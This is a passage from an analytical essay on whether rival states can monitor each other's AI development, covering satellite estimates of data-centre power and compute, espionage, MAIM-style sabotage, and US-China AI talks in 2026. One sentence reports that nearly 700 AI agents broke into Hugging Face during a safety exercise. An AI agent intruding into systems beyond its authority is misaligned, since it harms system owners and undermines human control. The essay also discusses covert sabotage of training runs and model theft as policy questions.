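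The other case is Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, to house about 200,000 AI chips. The analyst identified three substations. The local utility had published a satellite image that labelled two of them as 8 MW and 150 MW. The third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so she inferred that it had the same capacity. The utility's own figures confirmed this, for a total of 300 MW, but the utility had announced those figures five months before the date of the image, so the test was not blind. An estimate based on the cooling equipment gave a much wider range, about 200 to 500 MW.

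In Memphis, local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the original 35 could also have been counted from a satellite image. But the analyst also had a chartered flight, public permits and information from the utility, and a government watching a closed country might have none of these.

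Satellite images are better for tracking construction than work inside a finished building. Before the roof goes on, the layout of a data centre's foundations may suggest how many racks of chips it will hold, but afterwards the outside changes little. Clouds can block the view, and smaller data centres may occupy ordinary commercial buildings. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it was hard to determine the number of chips, their type and their power use from images.

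### Counting fans

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, has since made progress in estimating power use. Almost all the electricity that chips consume becomes heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts count and measure the cooling units and fans, then apply formulas derived from the specifications of hundreds of products. This gives the site's IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment, which excludes lighting, cooling and other losses.

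At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. It adjusted its formulas using some of the same data it tested them on, so errors at unfamiliar sites could be larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, far too much for its size.

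The largest site Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from Epoch AI, lists Colossus 2, a newer site in Tennessee, at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. The record capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI compute, but the true share could be between 30 and 78 percent. Most of the sites are American. An intelligence agency with sharper cameras and more analysts would presumably find more.

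Observing Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is closer to one rival watching another. In March 2026 one of its buildings had cooling towers, but no water vapour rose from them and a crane still stood overhead, so analysts judged that the building was not fully operating. By 12 May, streaks of colour in the image showed that fans were turning, and cars were parked outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that by August the whole site had 170 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Most of the dates came from the images, but the estimate of the number of chips also relied on company disclosures and on what was known about Huawei's products.

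### Heat and electricity

Infrared sensors could show that a hall was running even if its fans were out of sight. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for finding concealed sites. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution, but the Federation of American Scientists still treats thermal monitoring of data centres as a subject for future research. An observer can't tell from heat alone whether a building holds AI chips or ordinary servers, or whether it is a data centre or a factory. Epoch sometimes uses thermal pictures from drones, but flying a drone over a rival's territory would raise the same legal objection as the U-2 flights did.

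A record of electricity use would show how a site's activity changed over time. Wasil and colleagues expect that a foreign government would get any unpublished figures through espionage or with devices that measure activity on the grid. They think this method would catch only large violations. Scher and Thiergart calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. When they wrote, around 500 data centres had capacities above 10 MW, and most data centres of that size contained no AI chips.

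### Chips and money

A sudden rise in imports of advanced chips could reveal a project before its building was finished. The watching country can often get this information from its own exporters. Trade records can also expose a false explanation. In a nuclear example from Baker, Syria told international inspectors that it had bought a large quantity of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but according to the shipping documents it was for filtering acid.

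Import records miss smuggled chips and those a country makes for itself. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024. A Chinese manufacturer was producing them in China, so import records could help only indirectly, by showing purchases of foreign machines and materials.

Large data centres cost so much that the spending is hard to keep out of published accounts. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or nearly $4 billion for 100 MW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) estimates which companies own Nvidia's chips by combining Nvidia's disclosures with analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Governments can also require their own banks to report suspicious purchases. But company accounts rarely show what a particular building contains, and a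 secret state programme need not publish accounts.

### Papers, people and networks

Developers reveal some of their methods and results in papers, and job advertisements may hint at what they plan next. They are less open about hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40 percent of leading models. News reports have often said that the Chinese company DeepSeek trains on Huawei chips, but its technical reports do not mention this. Rivals can test a released model directly, but its developer chooses when to release it and may be keeping back a better one.

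Insiders can describe plans that satellites cannot photograph. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that DeepSeek intended to use a data centre of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, part of which might open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed this, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Sources may exaggerate or know only part of a project. When a transcript about DeepSeek's computing infrastructure leaked, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* had to check the transcript's technical claims against company disclosures and supply-chain data.

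Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. A whistleblower who helps a foreign rival would run much greater risks, and their government might stop them from making contact. But secret sources have worked before. Baker reports that international inspectors learned of undeclared nuclear sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence agencies. This record is encouraging, but it leaves out any sites that were never found.

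Intercepting signals would probably reveal less about AI development than it did about missiles, which broadcast telemetry during tests, because the data from a training run can stay on cables inside the building. An intelligence service might still intercept messages among the staff. If it broke into the computers, it could read the code, training records and test results, which would reveal far more about capability than any photograph. It might also be able to copy the model.

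### From megawatts to operations

Suppose that satellite images show a data centre with 100 MW of IT power, and that each H100-class chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts (kW). Dividing 100,000 kW by 1.4 gives about 70,000 chips. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 35 percent of it for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is

70,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

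That is about 19 times the 2024 figure for the most powerful models. The power per chip combines Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each, with the 14 percent that Epoch AI adds for computing equipment outside the AI servers. The peak speed is roughly that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The 35 percent and the 90 days are assumptions, and an image of the building would not reveal either.

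The power needed for a given amount of computing also varies widely between sites. Horinger uses about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives Horinger 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, although it has 18 percent of the power, which implies that Colossus 2 uses about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Result, in units of 10²⁶ operations |
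|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| IT power lower or higher by a factor of 1.4 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| 2.1 or 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent | 1.3 to 3.4 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 3.8 |
| 20 or 50 percent of peak speed | 1.1 to 2.7 |
| 30 or 180 days of training | 0.6 to 3.8 |

If all the errors ran in the same direction, the answer could be as low as 1.8 × 10²⁵ or as high as 2.7 × 10²⁷, a range of about 150 to 1. That is unlikely, and knowing the type of chip would narrow the range considerably. Without it, even the estimated number of chips can be far off. The 1.4 kW rule would give Horinger about 121,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Epoch's estimate. Confusing IT power with the power of the whole facility would add a further error, since facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

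### Why compute does not reveal capability

The calculation also assumes that the whole site spent three months training one model. The chips might instead have been used to answer customers' questions, run many small experiments or do work for another company. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives detailed estimates of the site's power and compute but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". A site's user can also differ from its owner, as at Colossus 1, where Epoch lists Anthropic as the user and the owner is the company Epoch now calls SpaceXAI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China is using compute without something like a requirement to identify customers.

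Better training methods weaken the link between compute and capability every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. After two years, a result that once took 100 MW would take about 11. They also cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, which would reduce the 11 MW to about 4. Past rates may not continue, but if they did, a conspicuous 100 MW project could within two years be done at a site smaller than the 6 MW one that Scher and Thiergart think power use would not expose. The same improvements help whoever has the most compute, so an outside count of compute is a better guide to who is ahead than to what anyone's models can do.

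Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, or let it spend more computation on each problem when people use it. Neither requires a new data centre. A group including Huawei claimed to have retrained all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend chips (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*). If the cluster was close to that minimum, it needed only a small fraction of the power at Horinger. Once a model is available to download, others can use it without the compute that went into training it.

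A training run can also be split among several sites. Google trained early versions of its Gemini model across more than one data centre. Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. They argue that a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford this if it made the run 30 percent more expensive. An observer would then have to find the sites and work out that they were cooperating.

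All these methods work less well against a government that tries to hide its AI development. Wasil and colleagues accept that a state can evade each of them and recommend using several together. To conceal a very large project, a government would have to disguise its building, power supply, chip purchases, spending and staff, and one mistake might give it away. Scher and Thiergart doubt that combining methods would reveal small sites, because they think a state that had the chips could probably hide 5,000 of them. They would rather track chips from the factories able to make them, of which there are fewer than 20. That would be more reliable, but it would require inspectors or devices built into the chips, and therefore the cooperation of the state being watched.

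### Silos and server halls

A data centre is easier to photograph than a missile silo, but the photograph is harder to interpret. Counting silos was enough to check the 1972 freeze, but a data centre may contain AI chips or ordinary servers, and the chips may be training a model or serving customers.

Counting data centres resembles counting launchers for missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), which left the number of warheads unknown. Flight tests helped American analysts estimate that number, but a developer can test a model indoors.

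Data centres, like silos, take a long time to build. The Federation of American Scientists says they usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. A rival could therefore use satellites to check a limit on the number or size of very large data centres. A limit on training runs would be much harder to check from orbit. If an agreement set the limit at 10²⁶ operations, the 100 MW site in the example could exceed it in about 47 days without any new construction.

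## Whether rivals could tolerate each other's monitoring of AI

Satellites can find a rival's large data centres, but learning what the chips inside are doing usually requires a source in the building or a hack of its networks. A government might tolerate satellite photography but not hacking, so the two kinds of monitoring have to be considered separately.

The argument from the satellite precedent runs roughly as follows:

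1. Each side can watch the other from outside, without entering its territory.
2. Both sides gain from watching.
3. What the watcher sees harms the watched side less than it reassures the watcher.
4. Obstructing the watcher is costly or risks escalation.
5. What the watcher sees answers the question that matters.
6. Both governments can live with the watching politically.

If all six conditions hold for AI, rivals should be able to tolerate each other's monitoring without first agreeing to do so. Photographs of data centres meet most of these conditions but provide only part of the answer. Break-ins could provide much more of it, but they fail most of the other conditions.

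### Watching from outside

Photographing a data centre from orbit requires no new permission. Governments have photographed missile bases with the same kind of satellites, in the same kind of orbits, since the 1960s, and private firms now sell satellite pictures. It is unclear whether any government has protested against pictures of its data centres. Public silence would be weak evidence of acceptance, because the first Soviet complaints about satellites were private. But a government that did protest would have to explain why data centres deserve more privacy than airfields.

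One objection is that the treaties that protected satellites were mainly between Washington and Moscow, and neither the 1972 agreements nor New START bound China. However, the superpowers tolerated each other's satellites for a decade before any treaty protected them, and China has its own reconnaissance satellites, which it would not want others to attack.

A hacker can also work without leaving home, but his software runs on machines inside the rival's territory, so in this respect he is like a U-2 pilot. Sislin and Caddell drew a similar parallel in 2017, writing that cyber intrusion now provokes the kind of anger that overflights once did. In their view, a rule against a form of spying works best when it has clear precedents and the victim can detect the spying and identify who is responsible. The U-2 broke a well-known rule, and Soviet radar could track it. The law on hacking is less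 clear and victims often cannot trace an attack, so hacking is harder to restrain than the U-2 was. That difficulty does not mean victims tacitly accept hacking, because they may not know it is happening.

Intrusion into a rival's computers also allows more than observation. A U-2 pilot could only photograph a missile, but a hacker who reaches the right computers can copy the finished model and may be able to sabotage the next one.

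### Who gains from watching

Daley makes the strongest case that one side may gain too little. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute and let each other monitor it. Both could keep developing AI without being taken by surprise. He thinks they might accept this if neither expected a temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if the burden of an emergency effort to catch up outweighed the value of secrecy. A leading country that expects a lasting monopoly has no reason to join, because the warning would help its rival respond in time.

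The missile race partly answers this, because the United States learned that it was ahead only when its satellites revealed it in 1961. A leader in AI also needs to know whether its lead is real, and it may waste money or take risks if it overestimates its rival. It also cannot be sure of keeping its lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

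However, the side that was behind in 1961 had more to hide, whereas in AI the leader probably does, because a follower can copy methods that it could not have invented as quickly. This supports Daley's argument, but mainly for monitoring that requires the leader's cooperation. A leader cannot refuse to be photographed from orbit and can only interfere with the satellites or try to hide from them.

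### What the watched side loses

A satellite picture shows where a data centre is and roughly how much power it can use. An attacker could use this information, and data centres are much easier to destroy than the hardened missile silos of 1972. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and estimates that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long. But the pictures add little to the danger of an attack, because many sites are already public knowledge and a nuclear power that lost its data centres would still have its nuclear weapons.

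Pictures showing which Chinese sites are growing may do more harm in the trade dispute, because they could help Washington judge whether its limits on chip exports are working and where to tighten them. The Commerce Department has already added restrictions on advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organizations could rent computing power without buying the hardware, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Pictures of Soviet silos posed no comparable risk to Moscow, since it built its missiles without American parts.

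Daley warns about the monitoring that would come after photographs, when a government lets its rival see how the chips are being used. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how fast a country could mobilize its computing power and which sites do national security work.

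Removing the sensitive details may not be enough. Daley points out that even a series of bare compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better software. The monitored government would have to assume the worst and provide less information. That would leave its rival less certain and inclined to ask for more, so a better monitoring system can make a deal harder to reach.

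This cycle is a risk but not inevitable. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the monitored side check what information leaves its facilities. He says researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement with a hostile state. Satellite photographs avoid part of the problem because the monitored government does not supply them and cannot withhold them.

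An intruder in a laboratory's network has no such limits and can take anything within reach, and the laboratory may never learn what was taken. This probably harms the watched side at least as much as it reassures the watcher, especially if the intruder takes a copy of the model.

### The threat of sabotage

The risk of escalation helped protect satellites from attack. That risk is almost absent for network intrusion, because a state can shut out a hacker by changing passwords and repairing software in its own buildings, and nobody can reasonably complain about that.

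Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (now Meta's chief AI officer) suggest where such a penalty might come from. A state that races to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, may dominate its rivals if it succeeds and keeps control. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals have reason to stop the project in either case, and they have easy ways to do it. Hackers or insiders could quietly spoil the training, and if that failed, a rival could attack the cooling or power supply or, in the extreme, fire missiles. On this account, a state that foresees this response will not make the attempt.

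Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes the leading AI powers' position and needs no treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as one version of a broader arrangement in which states keep AI capabilities low by threatening sabotage, and adds that the threat alone might lead states to police themselves.

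MAIM depends on espionage, because a state has to know which project to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think such spying is easy. They write that, for most companies, a spy would need only one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service. A state that shut out all spies might make its rivals fear the worst and strike. The threat of sabotage also gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on spying alone. The model for these inspections is the Open Skies Treaty, which used unarmed flights to show that neither side was hiding missile deployments.

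If sabotage is as easy as they say, a state has a reason not to bid for dominance, but it does not follow that it would tolerate its rival's spies. A government that expects spies to guide saboteurs has a stronger reason to catch the spies. By 1972 Moscow could tolerate photographs of its silos because enough of its missiles would have survived an attack to strike back. A sabotaged training run offers no comparable means of retaliation.

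Actions taken under the scheme would also be easy to misread. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation with espionage on the lowest rung. Stealing a model is one rung higher, alongside secret attacks on training. But a company that finds an intruder may not know which of these he intended, because the same access could serve for all three. They want each side to make its readiness to attack well known, so that nobody misjudges an incident. They also recommend attacks that look like the ordinary faults common in training. Once rivals know that such attacks happen, any failed training run may look like one, much as burning gas pipelines looked like Soviet lasers in 1975.

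Another difficulty is that the same strategy calls for strong security to keep models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Today's defences can probably stop a criminal gang without stopping a superpower's intelligence service, but a company that can improve its defences further is unlikely to hold back so that foreign spies can still get in.

### Whether the pictures answer the question

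In 1972, each superpower could answer its main question about the other by counting launchers. With AI, a government wants to know whether its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage or lose control of a dangerous system, and a count of data centres is only a rough guide to either.

Researchers who would base AI agreements on unilateral monitoring, such as Wasil and colleagues, do not claim otherwise. Their argument best supports starting with methods that need no negotiation. The SALT negotiators started in a similar way, limiting launchers and leaving warheads for later. An agreement on very large data centres could do some good before anyone knows how to verify limits on what a model can do.

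Daley accepts verifying compute in the near term for a similar reason. A very large training run needs so many chips and so much power that it can leave evidence before the model is finished. But he does not expect compute to remain a good guide to what a model can do. Monitoring also has to be fast, because if a government discovers a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

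Even good evidence would leave governments to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. American opponents of a ban pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. The effect was real, but its usefulness for cheating depended on geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. The treaty signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

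Daley takes this history from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher and expects similar arguments over AI. Opponents of an agreement could treat every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that verification is impossible, and some of their objections would be sound. Answering them would require more intrusive monitoring, which would revive the fear of espionage. He suggests that both countries test monitoring methods together before their positions harden. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades.

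Intrusion could answer many of the questions that photographs leave open. But a government could hardly show the evidence to its rival, or to the public, without revealing how it got in. Intrusion would also be an unreliable long-term source, since the rival could block access at any time.

### A leader and a follower

The repeated game used earlier for the superpowers can be adapted to AI. As before, a state tolerates monitoring if *d*, the weight it puts on the next round, is at least (*c* − *k*)/*b*. For intrusion, interfering means shutting the hacker out, so *k* is set to zero. The numbers are again invented.

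| | Leader, photographs | Follower, photographs | Leader, intrusion | Follower, intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of seeing, *b* | 2 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Cost of being seen, *c* | 2.5 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Cost of interfering, *k* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest *d* at which it tolerates | 0.75 | 0.2 | 4 | about 0.33 |

At a *d* of 0.9, both sides tolerate photographs. The follower would also accept both sides hacking each other freely, because it has more to learn than to lose. The leader would accept this only if *d* were greater than 1, which is impossible.

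The game can also represent a leader who expects to win outright. Suppose that in each round there is a chance *q* that the leader gets so far ahead that nothing the follower does afterwards matters. The next round is then worth only *d*(1 − *q*) to the leader. With *d* at 0.9, it tolerates photographs only if

0.9(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.75,

which means that *q* can be no more than about 0.17. A leader that puts its chance of final victory at one in five per round would start to interfere, although it tolerated the same satellites when it expected a long contest. This is Daley's argument about lasting advantage, and it suggests that even an accepted practice could break down near the end of a race.

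The game leaves out the follower's other choices. A follower that expects to lose permanently might turn to sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict. The game also assumes that a state must either tolerate the satellites or interfere with them. A state could instead hide its work under a roof, as both superpowers did, but a roof over a data centre hides the chips while leaving the substation visible.

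### Governments and companies

Governments probably find satellite photographs easier to tolerate now than they did in 1962. A private analyst can publish a picture of a Chinese data centre without any president having to claim or defend it. Neither Washington nor Beijing has to acknowledge its own spy satellites, which Washington avoided doing until 1978.

Break-ins are harder to keep quiet, because a company that discovers one may announce it even if its government would prefer silence. They may also cause a public scandal, as the capture of Powers did, although leaders who want good relations can sometimes get past one. In November 2026 the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. President Trump and President Xi Jinping still held a friendly meeting that month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen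 even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But an allegation about one person is a mild test compared with the theft of a leading model.

Companies complicate even the monitoring that governments might accept. The Soviet and American governments owned their missiles and could decide how much to reveal about them. Most AI secrets belong to private developers, cloud providers and chip manufacturers, and Daley notes that each has different secrets and incentives. A developer may worry as much about a domestic competitor as about a foreign government. It could resist any inspection that might help either one, so a government that wanted a deal would first have to compel its own companies to comply.

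The companies would also bear much of the loss if their government chose to overlook foreign hacking. A president can decide to let a rival photograph American missile bases so that the United States can photograph the rival's. It would be harder to tell a company that a rival may keep its stolen model because American intelligence has stolen something useful in return.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

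The two governments have begun to discuss AI, but the topics they have announced are accidents and risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks in the United States in September, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. The White House named the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI.

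China's foreign ministry confirmed both the channel and the dialogue the next day, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Two days later its spokesman described the talks as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In these reports, neither government mentions satellites, espionage or any right to monitor the other's AI development.

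The channel could still affect how they deal with intrusion. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, breaking into computers in the other country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if something similar happened between the two countries, it was unclear how either would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A spy could also pass off a deliberate intrusion as such an accident, much as the CIA passed off U-2 flights as weather research.

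By mid-November, nobody had publicly settled what counted as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor also quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model would qualify. If it did, the channel could become a place to complain about AI espionage. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天 expected the November talks to cover common standards for grading risks and rules for reporting incidents. The rules would set which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government failed to report one. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

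Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Satellites could not do this, because a photograph cannot show whether a person or a program gave an order. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November.

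On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not trying to strangle it. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports that officers from both countries had met twice in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters. These contacts make it easier to ask about an ambiguous event, but they are far from an agreement on monitoring. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead. That is some evidence that the country in the lead need not avoid every discussion, though talking about accidents is a much smaller concession than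 accepting monitoring.

### What a non-interference clause would have to name

If the two governments did want to protect some monitoring of AI, they could begin with what satellites can already see. A clause modelled on the 1972 articles might read:

An agreement between rivals could allow each party to observe the other's data centres from outside its territory, airspace and computer networks, using satellites it operates or images it buys. It would not permit entry into the other party's networks. Both parties would agree not to damage, blind or jam a satellite that makes such observations, whatever else the satellite observes. They would also agree not to hide a data centre above 100 megawatts, or its power and cooling equipment, in a way that impedes this observation, though building practices listed in an annex could continue. Each party would have to ensure that companies under its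 jurisdiction follow these rules, and a joint commission would discuss questions about them in private.

Paragraph 1 names the means of monitoring, which the 1972 text left vague. It also includes commercial images, since much of what outsiders know about data centres comes from them. Paragraph 2 answers Harris's objection from the 1970s that a satellite might lose its protection while photographing something unrelated to the treaty.

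The list of building practices in paragraph 3 would help prevent arguments like those over silo shelters and submarine yards. The 100-megawatt limit is only an example. A lower limit would catch more sites but would be harder to check, and whatever the limit, a developer could split a training run among several sites that fall below it. The negotiators would also have to decide whether the rules covered data centres that their countries' companies owned or rented in countries outside the agreement.

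Paragraph 5 leaves the status of hacking roughly unchanged. A ban would be difficult to verify, and neither side would be likely to trust it. Permission would be worse, because it would expose the companies' most valuable secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues might want the clause to go further and keep data centres vulnerable to attack, since MAIM depends on that vulnerability. They suggest formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence. But a government would find it much harder to promise to leave its data centres vulnerable than to let rivals observe them.

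The commission would need people who could discuss an ambiguous image without revealing the full capability of their own satellites. The new incident channel is the closest thing the two countries have to such a commission, and Triolo expects it to need technical staff. Those staff could ask why a site had gone dark or why a new cover had appeared over its cooling equipment, if both governments agreed to use the channel for such questions.
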